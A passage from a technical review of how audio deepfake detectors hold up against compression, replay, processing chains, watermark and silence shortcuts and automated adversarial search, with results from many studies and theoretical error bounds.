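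Research on images had found the same narrow protection years earlier. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes. The networks beat human observers when tested on the distortion used in training. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

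Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. The networks handled all eight well but classified only 11 to 14% of images correctly under the missing noise. Random guessing would get about 6% right, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed a general explanation: training on one distortion protects against another to the extent that the two have similar effects on an image. To measure similarity, they used the representation h(x) that an ordinary image classifier computes for an image x. They described each distortion t by the average change it causes,

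v(t) = average of h(t(x)) − h(x) over a set of images.

The distance between a training scheme and a test distortion is then

min ‖v(a) − v̄‖, over many distortions a drawn from the training scheme,

where v̄ is the average of v over random versions of the test distortion. The formula uses the closest training example because a few similar examples are enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. The DeePen results fit this: adding 16 other families to the training data barely changed the detector's accuracy against high-pass filtering, echo or Gaussian noise.

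To test the explanation, researchers combined nine basic image changes in all 512 possible ways, trained a network on each combination, and tested it on 15 distortions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between a training scheme's distance from the distortion and the network's error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that ranking the schemes by distance or by error gives the same order. The correlation was only weak for brightness. Overlaying shifted copies of an image resembles motion blur, and schemes that included shifts did better on blur.

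If similarity drives the gains, a method that does well on a standard benchmark may do much worse on distortions unlike those in the benchmark. To test this, Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new distortions and built a test set from the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark. They adjusted the severity so that a network with ordinary training would have about the same error rate on both sets. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

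| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

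Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, lost nearly all of its benefit on the new distortions. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, kept more than half. Five networks that owed their robustness mainly to other things, such as more training data or a different design, showed no consistent rise in error on the new set, so the new distortions were not simply harder.

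Mintun and colleagues found that adding dissimilar distortions to the training data does little harm as long as the data also includes one similar to the distortion the classifier later faces. This is a reason to train on a wide range of distortions, which is more likely to include something close to an edit the developer never thought of. An opponent can still look for edits far from anything in that range.

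Later work on images suggests that the benefit can also transfer in only one direction. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025) studies signals that people add to their photographs to make face-swapping software fail. It reports that signals prepared for blur also survived noise, but those prepared for noise failed almost completely after blur.

### Compression and laundered audio in ASVspoof 5

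The evidence from audio is less clear, especially for codecs, the programs that compress recordings. ASVspoof 5 applies many codecs to its test recordings, including EnCodec, which compresses sound with a neural network. If Mintun and colleagues are right, training on EnCodec should protect against it best.

*Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes training on a set of distortions with one left out at a time. Leaving out EnCodec lowered average accuracy on distorted audio the most, from 74% to 68%. Leaving out time stretching lowered it by only one point, perhaps because pitch shifting was still in the set.

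Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025), in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, found almost no benefit from EnCodec augmentation on ASVspoof 5. Their detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 7.68% without augmentation and 7.58% with EnCodec, even though they had traced most of its errors to compressed genuine recordings. A mixture of white noise, room acoustics and RawBoost lowered the EER to 3.57%. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) also reports no improvement from adding random codecs, but no substantial gain from RawBoost either.

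The XMUspeech team suspected that the ASVspoof 5 training data already contained some compressed audio. If so, the lack of benefit from training on codecs is compatible with the similarity account, because adding examples helps little when the data already contains similar ones. Similarity does not readily explain why training on noise and room acoustics more than halved the error rate of Lopez and colleagues' system on this test.

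Training on the same distortions as the test can even make a detector perform worse. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), a detector trained on the same types of noise, speed and volume changes as the test did significantly worse than one trained without them. By contrast, *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a system trained with all seven codecs from the ASVspoof 5 evaluation. It would have placed second in the open category for verifying speakers and rejecting fakes, but it also relies on a large pretrained speech network, so the codecs explain only part of that result.

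Ali, Subramani and Malik (2024) give the most detailed breakdown in *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection*. "Laundering" is their term for ordinary processing that can hide the traces of synthesis. They made nine altered copies of each of 18,235 ASVspoof 5 training recordings: five with different noises, and one each with reverberation, MP3 compression, resampling and a low-pass filter. They then added these 164,115 copies to the training data for AASIST.

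The system trained with the copies had an equal error rate (EER) of 25.3% on the ASVspoof 5 test. *ASVspoof 5* reports 29.1% for the organisers' AASIST, which was trained without them. The EER was generally lower for codecs more similar to those in the training list. It was 18.0% on MP3, which was in the list, close to the 16.9% on uncompressed recordings. It rose to 27.1% on EnCodec, which was not in the list, and to between 28.8% and 32.5% on three codecs that work at a telephone-like sampling rate of 8 kHz.

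The list of distortions was also narrower than it looks. The low-pass filter cut frequencies above 8 kHz, but recordings with 16,000 samples per second contain nothing above 8 kHz, so the filter removed very little. Two of the four resampling rates were higher than the original rate, so resampling to them discarded almost nothing.

The augmented detector had its highest equal error rate (EER), 56.7%, on unmanipulated speech from MaryTTS, an older synthesiser. Poor results under attack can therefore come from unfamiliar synthesis as well as from manipulation. The effect of manipulation can be seen separately in one group of fakes, where the synthesiser stays the same while the manipulation changes. On these fakes, Ali and colleagues measured an EER of 14.9% without an attack and 30.2% after Malafide, a filter optimised to fool deepfake detectors. Adding Malacopula, a second filter aimed at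 speaker recognition, raised the EER to 41.2%. Reverberation is also mathematically a filter, so the training data did contain the same type of operation as Malafide, but the reverberation filters were not chosen to cause errors.

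## Chains of ordinary processing and automated search

The DeePen tests applied one edit at a time, but an attacker can apply several in a row. Ordinary audio goes through such chains too. For example, someone might record a call in an echoing room, trim it, add music and upload it to a site that compresses it again.

### More chains than training can cover

Proteus, the testing tool that Müller and colleagues built at Resemble AI, can apply about 110 edits, counting each setting separately. A developer could easily train on all of them individually, but they can be combined into about 12,000 chains of two steps, 1.3 million of three (110³) and 146 million of four. If training uses a clip 100 times, with a new three-step chain each time, it covers at most 100 of the 1.3 million chains for that clip, or less than 0.01%.

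The training set as a whole covers more. ASVspoof 2019 has 25,380 training recordings, so 100 passes would give 2.5 million random draws, and about 85% of the three-step chains would be drawn at least once. But only 2,580 of those recordings are genuine, and only about 18% of the chains would be applied to a genuine one. With four steps, fewer than 2% of the chains would be drawn even once.

A detector doesn't need to see every chain. Mintun and colleagues found that a few similar examples can be enough, so the gaps matter most where a combination has an effect unlike any in the training examples. Some developers therefore train on random chains. *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detector of faked faces in images. During training, each image goes through up to 15 steps, drawn from 18 operations in shuffled order. The steps are meant to destroy the fine texture of the images,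 so that the network has to rely on shapes such as the edge where a pasted face meets the rest of the picture. They can't be meant to cover every chain, because there are more than a quadrillion ways to order 15 of the 18 operations.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Adding noise n to a speech recording x and compressing it with a low-bitrate codec c gives different results depending on the order. If the noise is added first, the result is c(x + n), and the codec reproduces the speech more coarsely because it uses some of its limited bits on the noise. If the recording is compressed first, the result is c(x) + n, and all the bits go to the speech. A detector trained only on compressed speech with noise added afterwards has not been trained on this coarser speech.

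Echo, reverberation, and high-pass and low-pass filters with fixed settings are all linear filters, so applying two of them in either order gives the same result, apart from small effects at the ends of the clip. The 1.3 million chains therefore include many near-duplicates. Codecs and clipping are not linear, so their position in the chain usually affects the result.

Müller and colleagues report signs that the edits in a chain interact. Resemble AI's detector scores clips from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake). In one three-edit chain applied to a genuine clip, the second edit raised the score by only 0.13 and the third by 0.51, the largest rise they saw from that kind of edit. They conclude that the second edit prepared the signal for the third. But the scale of the scores may explain part of the jump. Detectors commonly map an unbounded score to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the same change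 in the unbounded score look much larger near the middle of the range than near the ends, and the first two edits had already moved this clip's score 0.29 towards the middle.

### What Proteus found

Proteus uses a breadth-first search, trying short chains before longer ones. It first applies each edit on its own to every clip and ranks the results by how far the detector's score moved in either direction. It keeps the highest-ranked edits, extends each with every compatible edit, and ranks again. The search stops when extending the chains further brings little improvement. Chains that fail the quality check on words and voice never reach the detector.

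The published run used four genuine and four fake clips. It produced 17,405 candidate chains of two or three steps, of which 4,847 passed the quality check. That is about 2,200 per clip, a tiny fraction of the 1.3 million possible three-step chains, because the search drops chains that start weakly. It can therefore miss a chain whose first edit has little effect until later edits are added.

The 100 largest score shifts were all on genuine speech. The most effective two-step chain raised a genuine clip's score by 0.99, enough to turn a confident "genuine" into a confident "fake". Such shifts help an opponent who wants to discredit an authentic recording, as did most of the damaging edits in DeePen.

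The ranking doesn't show that the detector is safe against disguised fakes. If the threshold is 0.5, a fake that scores 0.9 needs to lose only a little over 0.4 to pass as genuine, and a shift of that size could easily miss the top 100. Müller and colleagues give no false acceptance rate for the run, and four fake clips would be too few to estimate one. Resemble AI was also testing its own product, and it withheld the settings of the successful chains. Withholding them makes the chains harder to misuse but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

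To reach longer chains, the researchers designed a learning agent. It uses a table of 1,260 values to estimate how much each type of edit will add to the score shift, given the type that came just before it. Because the table accounts for only the latest edit, the agent could not learn that a step works only after a particular pair of earlier ones. The researchers had no results for the agent when they published.

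### Searching and retraining as a defence

Resemble AI adds the most damaging chains to its training data, retrains the detector and runs Proteus again. It applies the chains to both genuine and fake recordings. If only genuine recordings went through them, the detector could learn to treat the traces of a chain as a sign of genuine speech, and an opponent could then add those traces to a fake.

The loop resembles the worst-of-ten training that Engstrom and colleagues used on images, but it searches between training runs rather than for each example during training. Their results suggest that training on the hardest cases should protect better than training on random ones. But Müller and colleagues give no error rates after retraining, so the size of the benefit for audio chains is unknown.

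A complete search can give a firm but narrow guarantee. At ten chains per second, testing all 1.3 million three-step chains on one clip would take about a day and a half, and testing the shorter chains would add only minutes. If no chain fooled the detector, the developer would know that this clip was safe from those edits at those settings, in chains of up to three steps. The result would not cover other clips, a fourth step, or settings between those on the list.

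Testing a random sample of chains takes less computation than testing every chain, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If 3,000 randomly drawn chains all fail to fool the detector on a clip, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all the chains would succeed. With 1.3 million chains in total, that could still leave about 1,300 that fool the detector, and an attacker using automated search needs to find only one of them.

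Even that calculation isn't valid for a guided search like Proteus's, because its candidates are not a random sample. If a second run finds nothing, the developer learns only that this search no longer succeeds from these starting clips, and an opponent who searches differently might still succeed.

Retraining can also move the weakness elsewhere, as in DeePen, where the detector retrained on all 17 families accepted more of the edited fakes than before. A developer who uses the loop therefore needs to check both kinds of error after each round, at a fixed threshold and on clips not used in the search. Recording how many candidates the search tries before its first success would also help. If that number rises from round to round, attacks are at least becoming harder.

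### Training a choice among detectors

In *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Li, Chen and Wei describe ROGUE, a system whose training includes a searching opponent. Training improves the choice of detectors but does not change the detectors themselves. A language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) reads basic facts about a recording, picks a detector, looks at its output, then either picks another or gives a verdict. Its reward is higher for correct verdicts and lower when it uses more computation.

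The opponent starts out equally likely to pick any of 15 distortions. For each training clip, it tries several and keeps the one that gives the language model the worst result. Distortions that cause many errors become more likely to be picked in later rounds. EnCodec, Opus compression, quantisation (coarser rounding of the samples), pitch shifting and time stretching ended up with high selection weights, while Gaussian noise and inserted silence ended up with low ones.

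ROGUE averaged 91% accuracy across the 15 distortions. The same system trained without the opponent averaged 88%, and the best single detectors averaged 89%. Nearly all of the gain from training with the opponent came from the five distortions with high weights, where average accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. On the other ten, both versions averaged at least 98%.

Someone attacking ROGUE would choose the distortion it handles worst, which is EnCodec. ROGUE was 67% accurate on EnCodec, compared with 62% when trained without the opponent and 50% for guessing. None of the four detectors that Li, Chen and Wei tested separately was more than 61% accurate on EnCodec, and choosing better among detectors can't help much when all of them do badly.

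The gains are also small enough to need confirming. Elsewhere in the paper, the complete system's average accuracy across all the distortions is 95% rather than 91%, apparently on the same test data, and the researchers don't explain the difference. On undistorted recordings from eight other datasets, ROGUE averaged 95%, while the two best single detectors averaged 97%.

ROGUE's opponent applies only one distortion at a time, so the results don't show how well the system would handle chains of distortions. Li, Chen and Wei note that the search grows exponentially when distortions combine, and that their opponent may miss manipulations that real attackers use.

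### Random chains in two competitions

The RADAR Challenge 2026 tested detectors on processing chains that were not found by search. Luong and colleagues passed every recording through the same list of possible steps in the same order, applying each step with its own probability and random settings. According to the organisers' web page, *Robust Audio Deepfake Recognition under Media Transformations* (2026), they kept some steps out of the development set to test how well detectors handled unfamiliar ones. The average number of steps in the table is calculated from the published probabilities.

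| | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 44,034 | 102,726 |
| Languages | English | English, Mandarin, Japanese, Vietnamese |
| Speech synthesisers | 6 | 10 |
| Average number of steps | About 3 | About 4 |
| EER of the baseline | 37.71% | 42.6% |
| EER of the development winner | 1.27% | 5.67% |
| EER of the evaluation winner | 4.63% | 5.10% |

The RawBoost-trained baseline did badly on both sets, but much of its error probably did not come from the chains. The development fakes come from an earlier dataset, on which Luong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested other detectors in *LlamaPartialSpoof*, before the processing was added. On the fully synthetic recordings, a detector trained on ASVspoof 5 had an equal error rate (EER) of 34.2%, and one trained on spliced recordings made from ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 32.1%. The RADAR baseline's EER was 37.71%. Its design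 differed from theirs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the processing added only four to six percentage points.

Unfamiliar synthesisers caused much of the difficulty. The detector trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 0.63% on fakes from YourTTS, which also features in ASVspoof 5, but 48.4% on fakes from the commercial service ElevenLabs. Processing can't make a detector much worse if it is already close to guessing on unprocessed fakes, so the RADAR baseline is poorly suited to measuring the effect of processing chains.

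The rise from 37.71% to 42.6% is also hard to explain, because the languages, synthesisers and processing all changed together. The organisers would have to run the same detector on the same recordings with and without the processing to isolate its effect.

The best teams' detectors handled random chains far better than the baseline did. But the rules let teams train on almost any public data, so they may have trained on recordings in the test languages or fakes from the same synthesisers. Luong and colleagues wrote their overview before many of the teams' descriptions were public, and they say they can't yet tell which methods or training data led to the better results.

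*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does describe the leading systems in a similar competition, where every team had to train on the same labelled recordings. The speech track tested detectors on 26 synthesis methods that were missing from the training data. About a fifth of the genuine test clips and a quarter of the fakes had a changed speed, volume or sampling rate. Only 5% of the genuine clips and 8% of the fakes had a combination of these changes, so the competition tested chains much less than RADAR did.

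The winning team, WaveShield, averaged the scores of three detectors built on the same pretrained speech network. It trained them on audio altered by noise, reverberation, codecs and simulated replay, in which a loudspeaker plays the recording to a microphone. Its Macro-F1, an average over the two classes that counts both missed clips and false alarms, was 90.71%. The runner-up combined four detectors and randomly altered 30% of its training clips.

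The fifth-placed team, NKU-HLT, used a single detector and reached 83.68%. Its training loss penalized any difference between the scores of a clean clip and its reverberant copy, a comparison that naive augmentation leaves out. All five leading teams used both pretrained networks and augmentation, so the ranking can't show how much either contributed.

A longer paper on the contest, also called *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the organisers' best baseline scored 76.73%, 14 points behind the winner. The top five systems' errors were concentrated on particular synthesis methods and on replayed speech. Replay is a chain of processing, since the sound passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. It remained difficult even though three of the five teams had trained on simulated replay.

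## What detectors listen for and what manipulation removes

A manipulation can make a detector misclassify a recording by erasing the traces that mark it as fake, such as the faint irregularities that a synthesiser leaves in the sound. It can also add a trace that the detector wrongly associates with one of the classes. Replay may do both, because the loudspeaker and microphone can blur the traces of synthesis while the room adds echoes that may have been more common in the genuine training recordings.

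Augmentation handles added traces differently from erased ones. A trace helps a network to classify only if it is more common in one class than in the other. If the developer adds the trace to genuine and fake training recordings equally often, it no longer helps the network tell them apart. Erasing a trace from some of the training recordings can push the network to use others that survive, if there are any, but it can't bring back the lost one.

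### A watermark as an added trace

Some speech synthesisers embed a watermark, an inaudible signal that identifies their output. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained the detector AASIST on two versions of the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, the original and one with a watermark in every fake but in no genuine recording. The model trained on the watermarked version had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.7% when the test fakes carried the watermark. When they didn't, it missed 80% of them, compared with 37% for the model trained on the original. When the researchers watermarked genuine speech, it classified 58% of the recordings as fake, compared with 0.3%.

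Augmentation fixed this almost completely. Müller and Debus trained a third version on the original recordings, genuine and fake, plus a watermarked copy of each. Watermarking genuine speech changed the share it labeled fake by less than one percentage point. On recordings without watermarks, its EER was 14.4%, close to the ordinary version's 13.8%. The fix worked so well because the developers knew the exact trace and could add it to both classes.

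A commercial detector had a milder form of the same weakness, and its vendor confirmed that the training data contained many watermarked fakes. Adding the watermark to 100 genuine English clips raised the number the detector labeled fake from 4 to 13. But it still caught nearly all fakes that had no watermark, presumably because it had also learned to recognize real traces of synthesis.

### Silence as a shortcut

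The watermark is an example of a shortcut, a cue that separates the classes in the training data but isn't a reliable sign of synthesis. Shortcuts also arise by accident. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) points out that genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019 tend to have longer silences at the start and end than fakes do, which makes detectors vulnerable to an attacker who adds silence. The paper predicts that attackers will also overlay breaths, lip smacks and room noise from natural recordings.

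In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested how much detectors depend on silence by adding four seconds of it to the end of each ASVspoof 2019 fake. They measured each detector's weighted error score at a fixed threshold. All the detectors in the table use the same pretrained network as the wav2vec 2.0 detector. The scores after the change are calculated from the published relative increases.

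| Training | Cost before | Cost with added silence |
|---|---|---|
| RawBoost | 0.004 | About 0.18 |
| Broader augmentation, including silence trimming | 0.203 | About 0.28 |
| RawBoost, with ASVspoof 5 recordings added | 0.006 | About 0.03 |

RawBoost does not change the length of silences, so it leaves this shortcut in place. Rubio and colleagues conclude that trimming silences in training removes the dependence, because the attack then raises the cost of errors by only 39% instead of more than 4,000%. But the detector trained with trimming had a much higher cost before the attack, and it still did worse than the first detector when both were attacked. Its augmentation included five other steps, so trimming may not be the cause.

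The researchers also argue that more data doesn't solve the problem, because the ASVspoof 5 training recordings have the same bias in their silences. The cost still rose fivefold, but it remained by far the lowest of the three. Silence at the start of the clip had a larger effect than silence at the end, but that result is harder to interpret because four seconds of silence may push nearly all the speech out of a detector's four-second input.

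Removing frequencies below 2 kHz from both classes made every detector perform much worse. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to lost evidence rather than to reliance on a shortcut, since much of the useful information in speech lies in that range. In general, filtering can lower performance for either reason.

### Replay through 109 pairs of devices

For *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller, Kawa and colleagues played genuine and fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again. Their dataset, ReplayDF, has 132.5 hours of audio in six languages, recorded with 109 pairs of loudspeaker and microphone. Half of the recordings are genuine, and the fakes come from four synthesisers. They trained the wav2vec 2.0 detector separately on five datasets. The best version's equal error rate (EER) rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% after replay.

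They then augmented the training data with room responses. A room response, or room impulse response, is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single perfect click. Convolution applies the response h to a recording x:

y[n] = h[0]x[n] + h[1]x[n−1] + h[2]x[n−2] + …

Each term is a delayed copy of the recording, scaled by one value of the response. The developers used responses measured in ReplayDF itself, an advantage a real defender would rarely have. The EER on replayed speech fell only to 11.09%. The next table shows the share of recordings the detector accepted as genuine at a fixed threshold.

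| Recordings | Original | Replayed | Original, after room-response training | Replayed, after room-response training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech | 98.3% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Bark fakes | 17.4% | 59.3% | 17.0% | 43.1% |
| VITS fakes | 17.8% | 46.6% | 24.3% | 34.2% |
| XTTS v1.1 fakes | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.3% | 23.8% |
| XTTS v2 fakes | 0.0% | 40.6% | 0.2% | 26.4% |

Replay raised the average false acceptance rate (FAR) across the four synthesisers from 9% to 45%, and augmentation lowered it only to 32%. Genuine speech was hardly affected.

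Müller and colleagues added noise to the original files, 15 to 40 dB below the speech, to test whether poorer sound quality explained the errors on replayed audio. The detection rate for fakes changed by −2.3 to +3.1 percentage points, depending on the synthesiser, and the acceptance rate for genuine speech did not change. They conclude that replay removes traces the detector relies on.

The test makes steady noise an unlikely cause, but it can't rule out other added traces, such as echoes, which might make a fake resemble the genuine training recordings. Training with room responses should make echoes useless for telling fakes from genuine recordings if developers apply the responses equally to both, but this training removed only about a third of the rise in false acceptances. The rest probably comes from lost traces or from replay effects that room responses don't reproduce.

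### What a room response fails to simulate

Convolution assumes that a sound twice as loud going in comes out twice as loud and otherwise unchanged. A small loudspeaker at high volume breaks this rule, because it distorts the sound and adds frequencies that were not in the recording. For the replay part of ASVspoof 2019, the organisers simulated the room and the loudspeaker separately, as Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *ASVspoof 2019: Spoofing Countermeasures for the Detection of Synthesized, Converted and Replayed Speech*. The loudspeaker model filters the signal and also its higher powers:

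y = h₁∗x + h₂∗x² + h₃∗x³ + …,

where ∗ stands for convolution. A single room response covers only the first term. To fit the model, Wang and colleagues measured 40 loudspeakers, each at a quarter and at three quarters of full volume. Convolution also leaves out background noise and the noise suppression and automatic volume control of many phones.

An earlier study, *Room Impulse Responses Help Attackers to Evade Deep Fake Detection* (Luong, Truong and colleagues, 2024), used convolution alone to add recorded room responses to ASVspoof 2021 fakes. The wav2vec 2.0 detector's EER rose from 2.34% to 4.00%, and that of a similar detector with a different back end rose from 2.78% to 5.90%. Both rises are far smaller than the 13.5 points in ReplayDF, though the speech and training data also differed.

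Training on room responses gave mixed results. With 234 recorded responses, the wav2vec 2.0 detector's EER on reverberant fakes rose further, to 8.30%. With 117,000 synthetic variants of those responses, it fell to 2.53%. The researchers suspect that the detector had overfitted to the small set. But the second detector did slightly better with the recorded responses (4.00%) than the synthetic ones (4.67%), so a lack of variety doesn't always do harm. None of the genuine test recordings had added reverberation, so the results don't measure how often these detectors would reject genuine speakers in echoing rooms.

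Training on real replays avoids the gaps in the simulation, but it makes the detector depend on particular devices. For *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) recorded replays in 16 combinations of devices, rooms and distances. They trained a wav2vec 2.0 network to distinguish genuine speech, fakes, and replayed versions of each. On familiar combinations and synthesisers, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, was about 98% for both replayed classes, so some difference between genuine and fake speech must have survived the replay. With new devices, a new room and new synthesisers, the score fell to 40% for replayed genuine speech and 49% for replayed fakes.

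A better detector trained on the same recordings recovered part of that loss. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger pretrained network, added hand-designed frequency features, and trained the detector to recognise synthesis and replay separately. The two scores rose to 61% and 69%, but on ReplayDF they were only 38% and 40%.

In a Chinese dataset built by He and colleagues, unfamiliar devices reduced detection more than unfamiliar synthesisers did. The detector recognised 97.0% of replayed fakes when only the synthesiser was unfamiliar, 83.0% when only the device was, and 73.8% when both were. Loudspeakers weaken high frequencies in different ways, particularly above 4 kHz, so replay through one device may remove a trace that another preserves.

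Training on real replays may still help more than training on larger amounts of artificial data. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) added about 70,000 clips to their training data, nearly all of them fakes, after playing or feeding them into real phone calls. On role-played fraud calls, this generally helped more than adding about 478,000 other clips. Nearly half of those were genuine speech processed to imitate fakes, using neural codecs or vocoders (the part of many synthesisers that produces the final waveform). With both additions, their preferred detector caught 76.3% of fakes played through loudspeakers when set to reject 1% of genuine speech.

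### How augmentation changes the cues a detector uses

Error rates don't show which cues a detector has learned. *Seeing is Believing* (Fullwood and Monrose, 2025) mapped them by blanking out one small patch of a spectrogram at a time. A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time on one axis and frequency on the other. If blanking a patch lowers the detector's confidence, the detector probably relies on that patch. The researchers marked the most important regions and compared their average size after different kinds of training.

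Four of the training schemes blank out random frequency bands and stretches of time. Developers might expect this to make a detector rely on more of the spectrogram, since any part could be missing. The table shows the results as correlations between the detector's answers and the true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Average region size | Unaltered | Telephone codec | Noise | Opus codec |
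|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 23.2 | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.308 | 0.115 |
| One wide band, one time gap | 45.0 | 0.998 | 0.552 | 0.030 | 0.051 |
| Two wide bands, two time gaps | 17.9 | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.276 | 0.223 |
| Two narrow bands, two shorter gaps | 72.3 | 1.000 | 0.608 | 0.084 | 0.111 |
| Two wide bands, two shorter gaps | 18.7 | 1.000 | 0.702 | 0.167 | 0.200 |

Two of the schemes enlarged the regions and two shrank them. The schemes in the last two rows differ only in the maximum width of the blanked bands, yet one produced regions nearly four times as large as the other's. Developers therefore can't assume that similar augmentations lead classifiers to rely on similar cues.

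In Fullwood and Monrose's results, the two schemes that enlarged the regions did worse under every distortion than the two that shrank them, although Fullwood and Monrose associate wider regions with robustness. The maps may also be less reliable for these detectors, because training with blanked spectrograms teaches a network to cope with the kind of gap that the mapping introduces.

The maps were more useful for designing a new augmentation. The telephone codec removes everything above 4 kHz, and the unaugmented detector relied partly on that range. Fullwood and Monrose replaced the frequencies above 4 kHz in each training recording with those of another recording chosen at random. The high frequencies still sounded like speech but no longer indicated the class, so the network had to rely on cues at lower frequencies. Performance rose from 0.751 to 0.878 with the telephone codec, from 0.308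 to 0.600 with noise, and from 0.115 to 0.773 with the Opus codec. On unaltered recordings it fell from 0.997 to 0.936, because the network had learned not to rely on high frequencies, which are useful evidence when they are intact.

### Why some manipulations help fakes and others incriminate genuine speech

Whether a detector accepts fakes or rejects genuine speech depends partly on what it does when it finds no familiar cue. The best detector in the ReplayDF experiments apparently accepted speech unless it found traces of synthesis, so replay helped fakes pass and had little effect on genuine speech. A detector that flags any sign of processing tends to reject genuine speech instead. Time stretching had this effect on detectors in the DeePen experiments, and the largest score shifts in Proteus's search were also on genuine speech.

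Depending on the training data, the same manipulation can make a detector mistake fake speech for genuine or genuine speech for fake. Müller and colleagues warn that noise differs between genuine and fake recordings in older datasets such as ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild, so detectors can learn to equate poor quality with fakes. Such detectors then classify nearly all replayed speech as fake, including genuine speech. The versions trained on these two datasets were 55% and 53% accurate on ReplayDF, where classifying every recording as fake would be 50% accurate.

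Even processing that improves sound quality can cause a detector to classify genuine speech as fake. *AUDDT* tested the wav2vec 2.0 detector on real recordings after speech enhancement, which removes noise and restores damaged sound, often with a neural network. The detector classified 82% of them as fake. It also classified 98% of the WaveFake recordings as fake. *AUDDT* counts these as genuine because they are real speech passed through a vocoder, with the words and voice unchanged.

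Others would call that last result a success. Fullwood and Monrose use the same WaveFake recordings as examples of fakes, and Delgado and colleagues deliberately label vocoded genuine speech as fake in training. *AUDDT* argues that this practice will cause false alarms as more phones and meeting apps enhance speech with neural networks. Researchers also disagree about how to label replayed genuine speech. ReplayDF counts it as genuine, while Zhang and colleagues count it as fake in their two-class tests, because a fraudster could replay a victim's real words.

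The right label for enhanced speech depends on the purpose. A bank checking whether a voice is synthetic should count it as genuine, but a court checking whether a file has been altered needs to know about the enhancement. *What Counts as Real?* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each recording two labels, one for its source and one for whether it was processed.

Training on processed versions of both genuine and fake speech fixes much of the problem, as it did for watermarks. One two-class detector initially recognised only 12% of genuine recordings as genuine after neural restoration. Adding restored genuine and fake speech to its training data raised this to 88%.

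But the source remained harder to identify in processed speech. In one test on ASVspoof 5, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues changed the voice quality of half the recordings, for example by making voices breathy or creaky. Their four-class detector detected the processing almost every time. It misclassified 5% of unprocessed genuine recordings as fake, compared with 34% of processed ones. The share of fakes misclassified as genuine rose from 2% to 11% with processing. Developers can use separate labels to see where the errors lie, but the labels can't restore evidence that the processing has destroyed.

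### The limit that no training removes

If manipulation makes genuine and fake recordings overlap, even a perfect detector will make mistakes. Let P be the distribution of genuine recordings after manipulation, and Q the distribution of fakes. The total variation distance between them is

V = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets of recordings A.

V is 1 if the two classes never overlap and 0 if they are identical. Any detector accepts some set A of recordings. It rejects genuine speech with probability 1 − P(A) and accepts fakes with probability Q(A), so its balanced error, the average of the two, is

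(1 − P(A) + Q(A))/2 ≥ (1 − V)/2.

With V = 0.8, the lowest possible balanced error is 10%, whatever the network or training data. The detector that reaches this minimum accepts exactly the recordings that are more likely under P than under Q.

Applying the same processing to both classes can lower V but never raise it. Convolution with a room response often loses little information on its own, because someone who knew the response could in principle undo it, except at frequencies it removes completely. Noise added afterwards can make the loss permanent by masking whatever the room has weakened. If an attacker manipulates only the fakes, V can rise, because the manipulation may leave a new trace.

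In practice, it is hard to tell whether a detector has reached this limit or is merely weak, because its measured error combines unavoidable mistakes with those a better detector would avoid. The EER is a balanced error, so any measured EER implies that V is at least 1 − 2 × EER. Apart from sampling error, the 11.09% EER on ReplayDF therefore implies that V is at least 0.78 and that the limit is at most about 11%, though it could be close to zero.

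Results on EchoFake show how easily a weak detector's errors can be mistaken for a limit on what any detector could achieve. Zhang and colleagues' best detector had an EER of 11.86% on unfamiliar conditions. A detector by He and colleagues reduced this to 3.05% on the same recordings, which raised the lower bound on V from 0.76 to 0.94.

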